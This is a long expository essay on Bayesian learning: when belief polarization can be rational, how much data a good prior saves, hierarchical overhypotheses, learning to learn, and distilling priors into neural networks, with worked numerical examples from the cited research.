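Suppose 90% of ill patients test positive and 10% of healthy ones do. A positive result then favours illness by 9 to 1. Two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of being ill. One trusts the test. The other believes the manufacturer swapped the positive and negative labels, so for her a positive result favours health by 9 to 1. When the patient tests positive, the first doctor's probability of illness rises to 90% and the second's falls to 10%. If a second, independent test from the same batch is also positive, they move to about 99% and 1%.

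Both doctors have followed Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky compares this sort of consistency to having five maps of a city that agree with one another but may not match the city. More results of the same kind will make the doctors disagree more, but they could test people they already know to be ill. If the second doctor is 99% sure that the labels are wrong, three positive results from such people would make her 88% sure that the labels are right.

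Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree see the same data and both become more confident in their own views. Many have treated it as plainly irrational. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when it is and when it isn't. They assumed that two people agree about how the variables in a situation depend on each other, and differ only in the probabilities they start with. If the hypothesis is the only thing that affects the data, the two must agree on the likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. This rules out polarization, but it also rules out the two moving towards each other, which psychologists had generally accepted as reasonable.

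Polarization is possible when another factor, such as the labels on the test, can affect the data by a route that does not pass through the hypothesis. The doctors agree about what each result would mean with correct labels and with swapped ones, and disagree only about which labels they have. To estimate how often polarization occurs, Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to three such structures, 20,000 times for each of two ways of choosing the probabilities. Beliefs diverged in 5% to 12% of the trials.

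They then went back to earlier experiments. In the best known, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one concluding that it does not. Supporters finished more convinced of the deterrent effect, and opponents less. Jern and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought researchers tend to find what they expect to find, and that most experts disagreed with the reader. Their example has a supporter, Alice, who gives deterrence a probability of 80% and gives only 20% to the experts believing in it. The chance that a study reports deterrence depends on both:

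| | Experts believe in deterrence | Experts do not |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters | 90% | 50% |
| It does not deter | 50% | 10% |

When the experts are right, two studies conflict with a probability of 18%. When the experts are wrong, their expectations and the facts push study results in opposite directions, and the probability of conflict is 50%. Alice therefore takes a conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they deny deterrence, her confidence in it rises from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, so the same conflict lowers his confidence from 20% to 12%.

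This explanation works only if readers took the two studies as a fair sample of the research. If Alice realized that the experimenters had deliberately picked one study from each side, she would know that the studies were bound to conflict whether or not the death penalty deters crime, so the conflict would give her no reason to change her view. Jern and colleagues offer a second model, in which people consider how strong the deterrent effect is. A supporter who thinks a very weak effect is improbable will attribute a study that reports one to error and take the other study more seriously.

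In a 1975 experiment, Batson had people read a single story, in which church leaders covered up a discovery that undermined the belief that Jesus was the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of that belief, and more religious readers became more certain. Jern and colleagues propose a model in which, if Jesus was the son of God, someone with a Christian worldview expects believers to face frequent challenges to their faith, while someone with a secular worldview expects few. The story therefore fits the first reader's prediction and contradicts the second's. Jern and colleagues model a 1991 study by Plous in a similar way. In that study, a description of a nuclear plant breakdown that operators had safely contained reassured supporters of nuclear power and alarmed its opponents.

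Their survey lists eight studies in all. Four of the others also showed people opposing evidence, on coffee and disease, the Kennedy assassination, stereotypes of gay people, and a range of political issues. Jern and colleagues think models like those for the death penalty might apply to these four. They left the eighth study out of their analysis because its participants chose which arguments to read, so they did not all see the same data. Nobody asked the participants in these experiments what they assumed about researchers or worldviews, and Jern and colleagues claim only that a rational explanation remains possible. Their models also do not explain why, in two of the studies, only people with strong prior beliefs diverged.

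To control what people assumed, they ran their own experiment with 417 participants. Each participant saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were, grouped into two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then received two contradictory test results. In one condition, the results named the most common disease in the likelier class and a rare one in the other class, so participants had good reason to dismiss the second result and grow more confident. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be accurate, 43% of participants in this condition did grow more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose results named only the two classes. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. The priors made a difference, but most participants did not respond as they should under the model.

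Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that accounts like this leave out an important part of the phenomenon, which is that real people can often predict which way their own opinions will shift. A standard Bayesian's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions she expects to hold later. Before the test, the trusting doctor thinks she is equally likely to end at 90% or 10%, which average to her present 50%. Each doctor knows that the result will divide them, but neither can predict which way her own opinion will go. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* points to ideological sorting, which makes people's beliefs shift in predictable directions. Dorst thinks that even predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions. The argument doesn't undermine the example of the two doctors, but it limits how much real polarization such cases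 can explain.

### Working out what each hypothesis predicted

When two people disagree about what an observation shows, it helps to ask what each of them expected to see, and why. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of disagreement over climate change, fits models of this kind to experimental data to help identify the background beliefs that make people's views diverge. A forecaster of AI progress can do something similar informally when a colleague draws the opposite conclusion from the same result.

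*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, argues that most of the work in updating is understanding each hypothesis well enough to say what it predicts. To say how probable an observation is under a hypothesis, a reasoner has to imagine in some detail a world in which the hypothesis is true, even if she thinks it unlikely. That is easy with a bent coin or a sick patient, because those worlds look almost exactly like this one. It is much harder with someone else's theory of how AI will develop. According to the essay, even people who have proposed such theories often cannot do it for their rivals' theories.

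The reasoner also needs at least one specific explanation that accounts for most of what she has seen, and preferably two. If a detective can't work out how anyone could have committed a murder, she can't say how probable a muddy footprint would be if the gardener did it. She should first establish the weapon and the time of death. Until then, according to the essay, even a vague sense that a clue points towards the gardener may mislead her.

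Understanding the hypotheses helps a learner avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one theory of AI gave a probability of 1/8 to the success of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, while a rival theory gave it 1/2. GPT-4's success is then two bits of evidence for the rival. Researchers later find that a new method of adjusting such models also works on GPT-4. If both theories gave this result the same high probability once earlier methods had worked, it adds no evidence, and the odds have still shifted by a factor of 4 in the rival's favour. Someone who counted each new paper as another two bits of evidence would have shifted them by a factor of 16 after the first paper.

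The essay offers no measurements, but the urn and the two doctors support its main claim, since in both cases the arithmetic was trivial once it was clear what each learner expected. It goes too far in saying that people can work with likelihood ratios alone and leave priors aside. That is true only when each hypothesis fully fixes the probability of the observation. "The patient is ill" does not, because the chance of a positive result also depends on the labels. For a doctor who gives probability s to swapped labels, the likelihood ratio in favour of illness is

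(0.9 − 0.8s) / (0.1 + 0.8s)

The likelihood ratio is 9 when s, the probability that the labels are swapped, is 0, about 2.8 when s is 0.2, and 1 when s is one half. In the last case, the doctor has no idea whether the labels are right and can learn nothing about the patient from the test, however accurate it is.

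## How much data a good prior saves

If the true hypothesis starts out with more probability, less evidence should be enough to make it the most probable. Yudkowsky writes in *Inductive Bias*, "The more inductive bias you have, the faster you learn to predict the future". He adds that this holds only if the bias concentrates probability on sequences of observations that actually occur. If it favours other sequences, the learner will learn more slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

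In the discussion below the essay, he says that the best possible prior gives probability 1 to the exact sequence that will occur, so a learner with that prior needs no evidence. But he denies that this is what a prior is for. He compares a prior to a camera, which can form a picture when a rock left in the sun cannot, but which doesn't have the picture printed inside it beforehand.

It is tempting to say that a good prior amplifies the evidence, but the word runs two effects together. A learner may need fewer bits of evidence because she started nearer the truth, or she may get more bits from each observation because her hypotheses make sharper predictions. Roughly,

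observations needed ≈ bits needed / bits per observation

The probabilities she gives her hypotheses determine the top of the fraction. What the hypotheses predict determines the bottom.

### Fewer bits to reach the truth

A learner that gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of w needs about log₂(1/w) bits of evidence to make it as probable as all its rivals together. If exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true and the learner starts by giving them equal probability, it needs about 10 bits.

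| Prior | Probability of the true hypothesis | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all 1,024 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 99% on a favoured 32, with the truth among them | 3.1% | 5.0 |
| 99% on a favoured 32, with the truth among the other 992 | 0.001% | 16.6 |

With the concentrated prior, the learner needs five fewer bits than with the flat prior if the truth is among the favoured 32, and 6.6 more if it is not. If the truth is among them 99% of the time, as the prior implies, she needs 5.1 bits on average. The concentrated prior saves data on average as long as the truth is among them more than about 57% of the time, so she can be badly overconfident and still benefit from it. The saving does not grow with the confidence she wants to reach, because getting from even odds to 99% takes another 6.6 bits with either prior.

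Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews a more general result about predictions. Score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to what then happened. An event she thought had an even chance costs her one bit, and an event she was sure of costs nothing. The losses add up to −log₂ of the probability she gave to the whole sequence. That probability is a weighted sum over her hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the sequence. Taking logarithms,

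her total log loss ≤ total log loss of someone who knew the truth + log₂(1/w)

This holds however long the sequence is. The swan-watcher who gave "all swans are white" a prior of 1/9 can lose at most 3.2 bits on an endless run of white swans. She gave a probability of 1/6 to the first four all being white, so she has already lost 2.6 of those bits after seeing them.

Solomonoff's prior gives each computable world a weight w of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the world's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so log₂(1/w) is K. In a world whose rules fit into a 1,000-bit program, a learner with this prior loses at most about 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the rules all along. Another computable prior can improve on this by at most about the length of the program that computes it. A prior built to give the right world a high weight therefore takes about as many bits to describe as it saves. Hutter adds that,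 for most worlds, no method can avoid making a number of errors proportional to K.

Rathmanner and Hutter give an example that fits the camera comparison. A learner repeatedly sees the same complicated picture, which no program much shorter than a million bits can produce. The bound on her total loss is about a million bits. After she has seen the picture once, she only has to learn that it repeats, and the bound on her future errors becomes very small. Her prior lets her recognize the repetition quickly, but she has to get the million bits describing the picture from the data.

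The bound limits the sum of the losses but not when they occur. A world can follow a simple pattern for a thousand steps and then switch to a complicated one, and the switch causes losses when it happens. Hutter notes that a bound on the total gives no guarantee about the next prediction.

The excess loss also keeps growing if the truth is a number on a continuous scale, such as the proportion of swans that are white. An ordinary continuous prior gives no single value a positive weight, and the loss grows by about ½ log₂ n bits over n observations for each unknown number. With a flat prior and a true proportion of 80%, Hutter's formula allows about 3.3 bits after 100 swans and 6.6 bits after 10,000. The prior affects this only through its density at the true value. A prior four times as dense there saves two bits after either 100 or 10,000 swans.

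### From bits to examples

Learning theorists have a similar bound for a learner who looks for a rule and does not use probabilities. Suppose the true rule is on a finite list H, and she picks any rule that fits all m of her independent training examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that even one of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance under δ, she needs

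m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose a learner sees ten yes-or-no features and wants a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 10%. If it considers only conjunctive rules, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and 140 examples are enough. If it allows every possible set of cases as a rule, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, and the bound requires 7,128 examples, although only 1,024 different cases exist.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and she may need fewer. If all the cases are equally common, she will see nine in ten of them in about 2,400 random draws. But then she is looking up answers she has already seen, like Mitchell's unbiased learner.

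About 30 of the 140 examples are needed for the 95% confidence, however short the list is. The rest are needed because of the list's length, at about seven examples per bit. The same argument works for a learner who has a prior and picks the most probable rule that fits, except that ln(1/w) replaces ln|H|, where w is the prior probability of the true rule. At these settings, the five bits that the concentrated prior saved reduce the number of examples needed by about 35.

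### What a prior is worth in observations

Statisticians often express the strength of a prior as an effective sample size, the number of observations it is worth. The simplest case is an unknown rate p, such as the proportion of patients a drug helps. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible rate a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After s successes in n cases, the learner's estimate of the rate is

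(a + s) / (a + b + n)

A learner with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if she had seen a successes and b failures before she began. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* that the prior's effective sample size is a + b. Laplace's rule is Beta(1, 1), so it is worth two observations. The table shows the estimates from three priors when the true rate is 0.8 and the data match it exactly.

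| Prior | Worth | After 8 successes in 10 | After 80 in 100 | After 800 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2), centred on 0.8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Beta(2, 8), centred on 0.2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

If the true success rates of different drugs vary just as the prior implies, the prior saves exactly a + b observations. On average, someone who uses the prior and n patients has the same squared error as someone who uses the plain success rate among n + a + b patients. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, a trial of ten patients is as accurate as a trial of twenty without the prior, while a trial of ten thousand gains almost nothing. Ten patients is a modest saving, but a learner who can apply the prior to similar problems can save ten on each of them.

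How much a prior helps in estimating a single drug's success rate depends on the true rate. Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2020), in *Quantification of prior impact in terms of effective current sample size*, object that the usual measure of a prior's worth ignores the new data, and so misses the information that can be lost when the prior conflicts with them. That loss can be much larger than the prior's nominal sample size. Suppose the true rate is 0.8 and two priors, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(2, 8), are each nominally worth ten patients. In a trial of ten patients, Beta(8, 2), whose mean is 0.8, gives the same expected squared error as the plain success rate among 40 patients, while Beta(2, 8), whose mean is 0.2, gives the same error as the plain rate among two. With 1,000 patients, the equivalents are 1,020 and 833. As the trial grows, the gain from Beta(8, 2) settles at about 20 patients and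 the loss from Beta(2, 8) at about 205.

For priors without such a convenient form, statisticians have to define what "worth" means. Morita, Thall and Müller (2007), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, start from a vague prior, update it on samples of increasing size, and find the sample size that gives the posterior closest to the prior they want to measure. They judge closeness by the curvature of each distribution's logarithm, which measures how sharply the distribution peaks.

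Other definitions can give quite different answers. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) proposes one under which a prior and N new observations are together worth, on average, the prior's effective sample size plus N. None of the earlier measures it examines meets this condition. Weru and colleagues report that as the tails of one heavy-tailed prior get thinner, its effective sample size falls under Morita's definition and rises under the newer one.

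Researchers who use data from earlier patients so that they can recruit fewer new ones have to choose how much weight to give the earlier data. With a fixed power prior, they raise the likelihood of that data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.3, which one trial used, makes a hundred earlier patients count as thirty. Weru and colleagues reviewed 37 mid-stage trials that borrowed information and allowed for some mismatch between the old and new data. Twelve applied a fixed discount, and only four of those explained how they had chosen it. One of the four was a trial of an HIV drug in children, where the researchers chose the discount by asking 13 paediatricians.

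### More bits from each observation

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised a number game that shows how the same data can support a narrow hypothesis more strongly than a broad one. A computer program picks a rule about the numbers from 1 to 100, then shows the player random examples that fit it. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, for instance, fit both "powers of two" and "even numbers".

Excluding 1, there are six powers of two up to 100 and fifty even numbers. Each example therefore has a probability of 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 50/6, or 3.1 bits, in favour of powers of two. Four examples give (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, each further example favours the smaller ones, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle. If the player had initially thought even numbers ten times as likely, powers of two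 would still be slightly behind after the first example, but ahead by about 480 to 1 after the fourth.

The size principle has to be combined with a prior. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 also fits, and the four examples favour it over powers of two by (6/4)⁴, about 5 to 1. The player should still prefer powers of two, because a programmer is much more than five times as likely to choose that rule as this arbitrary set.

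The number of bits an example provides also depends on how the example is chosen. Suppose the player picks the numbers herself and the program only answers yes or no. Both rules imply a yes for 16, so that answer does not help her choose between them. Asking about 10 would help, because one rule implies yes and the other no.

Hutter gives a case in which a sharp hypothesis saves an enormous amount of data. A learner who follows Laplace's rule has seen n ravens, all of them black. She gives a probability of

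(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

to the next k ravens all being black. After 100 ravens, that is only 9% for the next 1,000, and she would need to see about 99,000 black ravens before it reached 99%. A second learner gives half her prior to the hypothesis that every raven is black and the other half to Laplace's rule. After n black ravens, she gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to all future ravens being black, which is 99% after the first hundred.

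She risks little by including the sharp hypothesis. If she sees a white raven, the hypothesis is ruled out, and she makes the same predictions as the first learner from then on. By the bound on log loss, giving half her prior to the sharp hypothesis adds at most one bit to her total loss compared with using Laplace's rule alone.

A good prior saves the most data when each observation is least informative, as when the true hypothesis predicts nearly the same thing as a rival. If a treatment works 80% of the time, each case gives on average only 0.01 bits in favour of 80% over 75%. A learner who needs ten bits to tell the two apart therefore needs about 1,000 cases, and a prior that saves her five bits saves about 500 of them. In Tenenbaum's game, the same five bits would save her fewer than two examples.

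### When one example is enough

A learner with enough background knowledge can learn a general rule from a single example. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method in which a program starts with a definition of what it has to recognize and a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject. Given one example, the program proves from the theory that the example meets the definition. It then generalizes by keeping only the conditions used in the proof.

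In one case, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, this is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, standing on a blue end table. In the program's theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The program proves that the box is lighter than the table, then works back through the proof to a general rule: anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table. The rule leaves out colour because the proof doesn't use it. A learner without the theory would have needed more examples to discover that colour doesn't matter.

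Seeing the box could not make the rule more probable for a learner who had worked out the theory's consequences, because the rule already followed from the theory. Mitchell and colleagues say that methods of this kind extract more information from each example, which is misleading as a claim about evidence. They concede later in the paper that the method only deduces what the learner already knows implicitly, and in principle needs no examples.

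The example does help the program decide which consequences to work out. A program that derived every possible design for a cup would waste most of its computation on designs it will never encounter, and a real cup gives it a design worth deriving. The deduction can also be hard. The rules of chess imply the best strategy, but someone who knows the rules may still be unable to work it out.

Errors in the theory carry over to the rule. If an end table weighs 2 but the program uses the default of 5, it will wrongly conclude that a box weighing 4 can safely go on top.

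Mitchell and colleagues consider such a complete theory unrealistic for most real learning tasks, citing the stock market and the weather as examples. A weaker theory can still reduce the data needed by ruling out some hypotheses. Even a rough grasp of economics suggests that a company's cash reserves may affect its share price and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't. If a theory shows that five of ten yes-or-no features are irrelevant, only 243 of the 59,049 conjunctive rules remain. By the earlier formula, 85 examples are then enough instead of 140.

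### The paradox of ignorance

A learner who already knows a lot will usually change her mind less when she sees the next case. Suppose she gives a general statement a probability of 10%, and thinks that if it is false, each case has an independent, even chance of fitting it. Each case that fits doubles the odds that the statement is true, which is one bit of evidence. The first raises her probability from 10% to 18%, but the eleventh raises it only from 99.1% to 99.6%, because she has less left to learn.

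In the more troubling "paradox of ignorance", knowing more seems to leave a learner worse off. The paradox comes from Paul Christiano's work on how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2014). *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* retells it. Two agents want to know whether every number has a certain property. Every number does have it, but the agents cannot prove this from their axioms. Each has a machine that can check any number they choose, but takes longer for larger numbers.

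The stronger agent has enough computing power that it has already proved the property for many small numbers. It gives those cases probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them and must wait for slow checks of large numbers. The weaker agent has not proved the small cases, so it can check them quickly and count each one as evidence. If both agents start at 10%, with the same assumptions as before, ten small cases raise the weaker agent to 99% and leave the stronger agent at 10%.

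*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the stronger agent may be right to be less confident. It may know other reasons why the property holds for small numbers, which leave less for the general statement to explain. A commenter accepts this if a single reason covers all the small cases and does not apply to larger ones. But if each case has its own unrelated reason, the shared result still looks like a coincidence that the general statement would explain.

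The commenter also points out that the stronger agent cannot have reached its position by ordinary updating. If it had started with the weaker agent's prior and updated as it proved each case, it would also be at 99%, because the order of the evidence doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. Since it knows the ten cases and is still at 10%, they must not be evidence for the general statement under its prior. The commenter doubts that this removes the paradox, since a more accurate prior still seems to have led to a less accurate conclusion.

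The paradox probably reveals a fault in how these agents handle proofs rather than a general disadvantage of knowledge. *The Two-Update Problem* reports that its author and Scott Garrabrant found every prior they had considered took in proofs by some step that did not look like a Bayesian update. Log loss gives another reason to doubt that the weaker agent is better off overall. If an endless run of cases fits the general statement, each agent loses 3.3 bits in total, because each gave that statement a probability of 10%. The weaker agent loses nearly all of this on the first ten cases, which are quick to check, while the stronger agent loses all of it on later cases, which take longer to check.

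## How learning on earlier problems improves the prior for later ones

A learner can use data from earlier problems to improve her prior. With the better prior, she can infer more from each observation on any later problem that resembles the earlier ones, so she can solve it with less data.

### Bags of marbles

The standard example comes from Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some held only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws a single black marble from a new bag. She could conclude very little from that marble alone, but after seeing the earlier bags she can reasonably expect the whole bag to be black. She is relying on a more general hypothesis, that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and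 Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the word for any abstract knowledge that defines the hypotheses at the next, less abstract level.

They turned the example into a hierarchical prior, which has several levels, so that a learner can also use data on one bag to make inferences about the others. With two colours, it works as follows.

1. Each bag i has its own proportion of black marbles, θᵢ. The marbles that someone draws from the bag are independent draws at that rate.
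2. Two numbers describe the stack as a whole. β is the average proportion of black marbles across bags, and α measures how mixed the bags are. Each θᵢ comes from a Beta(αβ, α(1 − β)) distribution. If α is small, most bags are nearly all black or nearly all white. If it is large, every bag has about the same mix as the stack.
3. α and β have priors of their own, which Kemp and colleagues fix in advance. All values of β are equally likely, and α has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

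For a learner who knew α and β, the chance that the next marble is black, after k black marbles in n draws from a new bag, would be

(αβ + k) / (α + n)

Here α is the prior's effective sample size. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, one black marble gives a 2/3 chance that the next is black. With a Beta(0.05, 0.05) prior, α is 0.1, and the chance is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. The second prior is worth only a tenth of an observation, so the first marble largely determines the learner's prediction. The prior is still strong, because about 90% of its weight is on bags in which at least nine marbles in ten have the same colour. The first marble reduces the learner's uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to 0.92 bits under Beta(1, 1) and to 0.27 bits under Beta(0.05, 0.05), so it provides about nine times as much information under the second prior.

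A simplified version shows how she can get from the first prior to the second. Suppose she considers only these two priors, initially gives Beta(0.05, 0.05) a probability of 10%, and draws two marbles from each bag. The marbles match with a probability of 2/3 under Beta(1, 1) and 0.95 under Beta(0.05, 0.05), so each matching pair is about half a bit of evidence for the second prior. A mixed pair would be 2.9 bits of evidence against it.

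| Earlier bags, each with a matching pair | Probability of Beta(0.05, 0.05) | Chance that the second marble from a new bag is black, after one black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.95 |

People seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and others, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes, each uniform in skin colour but with obesity rates between 10% and 40%. Given one member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99% of the tribe was brown-skinned, but it needed many more cases before it predicted that most members were obese. A version with α and β fixed could not learn from the earlier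 tribes, and estimated 75% for both traits.

### Why the general rule can come first

A learner can know something about bags in general before she knows any individual bag well. In one of Kemp and colleagues' simulations, the model sees two marbles from each of 32 bags, which make 22 mixed pairs, five white pairs and five black ones. Two marbles leave the contents of any single bag very uncertain, but the 32 pairs together make it fairly clear that the bags are mixed. Cognitive scientists call this the "blessing of abstraction". It occurs because all 64 marbles provide evidence about α and β, while only two come from any given bag.

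How the observations are spread over the bags therefore matters. Suppose all the bags are uniform and the learner can draw 64 marbles. If she draws 32 from each of two bags, she will be nearly sure of those two and know little about the rest. If she draws one from each of 64 bags, she learns nothing about whether bags are uniform, because she never has two marbles from the same bag to compare. In Kemp and colleagues' model, drawing two from each of 32 bags gives the most confidence. In the simplified version with two priors, drawing four from each of 16 bags is slightly better than two from each of 32, at 19 bits compared with 17, while 32 from each of two bags gives only 7.5. The ideal number per bag depends on the priors, but in both versions drawing a few marbles from each of many bags is better than sampling two bags thoroughly.

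Kemp and colleagues suggest that some knowledge may look innate only because children acquire it so quickly. A child might learn that objects are rigid and hold together before she knows much about how any particular object looks or moves. The simulations show that this order of learning is possible, though not that children follow it.

### How many examples each task needs

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved a general result about how much related tasks can help one another. His learner faces n tasks, such as recognizing n different faces, and has m examples of each. She looks for a single hypothesis space that contains a good rule for every task. In his main application, a neural network with W adjustable weights computes k features of each image, and each task combines the same k features in its own way. For a given accuracy and confidence, it is enough for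 the number of examples per task to be proportional to

k + W/n

The first term is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and the second is the task's share of the examples needed to find them. Suppose k is 10 and W is 10,000, ignoring constants. One task alone needs 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 110, and with 10,000 tasks, each needs 11. The total across all tasks still grows with the number of tasks, but the learner has to find the features only once.

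How much she gains depends on how much the tasks have in common. If they share no adjustable features, W is 0 and extra tasks do not help. If they share everything, k is effectively 0 and the requirement falls in proportion to 1/n. The formula is an upper bound, but Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for features with yes-or-no outputs.

For the features to work on new tasks too, the number of tasks must grow roughly in proportion to W. The new tasks must also come from the same "environment" as the old ones, which in the theorem means that all tasks are drawn independently from one probability distribution. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, calls such an environment the central assumption of his Bayesian version as well. The guarantee covers only the average error across tasks, so if the best rules in the learned space have an average error of 1%,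 up to one task in ten could still have an error of 10%.

The learner also needs a family of hypothesis spaces to choose from, and Baxter calls the choice of family its "hyper-bias". If the family contains only the space of all functions, the learner is equivalent to Mitchell's unbiased learner, however many tasks it sees. Baxter argues that a hyper-bias is often much easier to choose than a bias, because it requires assuming only that some good set of features exists, without knowing what they are. In an experiment he describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

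### Teaching toddlers that names go by shape

Most object names that young children learn apply to things of similar shape. Cups, for example, vary in colour and material but share a basic shape. By about age two, children expect new names to work this way too, which psychologists call the shape bias. *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) tested whether teaching children the shape bias early would make them learn names faster.

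Sixteen 17-month-olds took part in the study, and half of them had a training session once a week for seven weeks. In each session, a child played with four pairs of objects that had invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then had to pick out another zup from three new objects, one matching the original in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A week later they took the same kind of test with new names and objects they had never seen. A child choosing at random would pick the shape match a third of the time.

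| | Trained children | Untrained children |
|---|---|---|
| Chose by shape, names from training | 88% | 36% |
| Chose by shape, new names and objects | 70% | 34% |
| New object names outside the laboratory, over eight weeks | 41.4 | 13.8 |

Parents recorded the vocabulary figures on a standard checklist. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, which suggests that the training had not simply made the children more talkative. But parents of trained children might have started naming more objects at home. To address this, a second experiment, with 24 children in three groups, had every family come in for sessions. One group repeated the original training. Another heard names for two pairs that matched in colour and two that matched in texture. The third played with the same-shape pairs but heard no names. The first group extended new names by shape 65% of the time,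 compared with 34% and 32% in the other two. Children in the first group also learned object names faster than children in the other groups.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had eight children and parents reported the vocabularies, though the replication and the second experiment's controls make the effect more credible. Kemp and colleagues' model, given similar training data, showed the same preference for shape, slightly stronger for familiar names than for new ones. The model does not explain the results of the third group, which should have learned the overhypothesis without hearing names. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realized that each pair was supposed to be one kind of thing.

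### Distilling a prior into a neural network

A neural network starts with a weak bias and usually needs a lot of data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give one the bias of a Bayesian program by training it on many related tasks. Each task was a formal language, a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Yang and Piantadosi had earlier built a Bayesian learner that could learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings, because its prior favoured languages with short definitions.

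McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from a prior of this kind. For each one, they trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy starting from them would learn that language better. After many rounds, they tested the network on 56 languages not used in those rounds, using between 1 and 10,000 strings of each.

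An ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The practised network came close to the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, which would have been too much for the Bayesian program. To learn each language this efficiently, though, the network first had to practise on thousands of others.

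In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues dispute that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a prior. They argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, and that the practice sessions only gave the network a better starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had also stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of strings. When Well and colleagues continued training for about 55 passes, the network's predictions on other strings got worse. They found this to some degree in all 56 languages.

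They also object to the scoring because it counted only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. One test language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, none with more than 16 As, the practised network had a perfect score, but it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, this limit rose to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right for any number of As.

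The first objection matters less here than the others. By Mitchell's definition, a favourable starting point combined with brief training is an inductive bias, whether or not it is also a prior. The practice helped the network learn the common strings from fewer examples. After ten training strings, with at most four As, it could handle strings of up to 51 As, so it was doing more than memorizing. But it did not learn the general rule, so the similar scores overstate how much of the Bayesian learner's ability it acquired.

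### Whether the prior itself changes

Yudkowsky claims that priors don't update, but he still accounts for learning how to learn, which he says in the discussion below *Inductive Bias* "is simply folded into the joint probability distribution". For example, the marble learner's initial weights of 10% and 90% already determine a probability for every possible series of marbles from every bag. The chances of 0.70 and 0.95 in the table are both conditional probabilities under that one joint prior, which stays the same. Her prior for the next bag does change, because it is a posterior given the bags before it.

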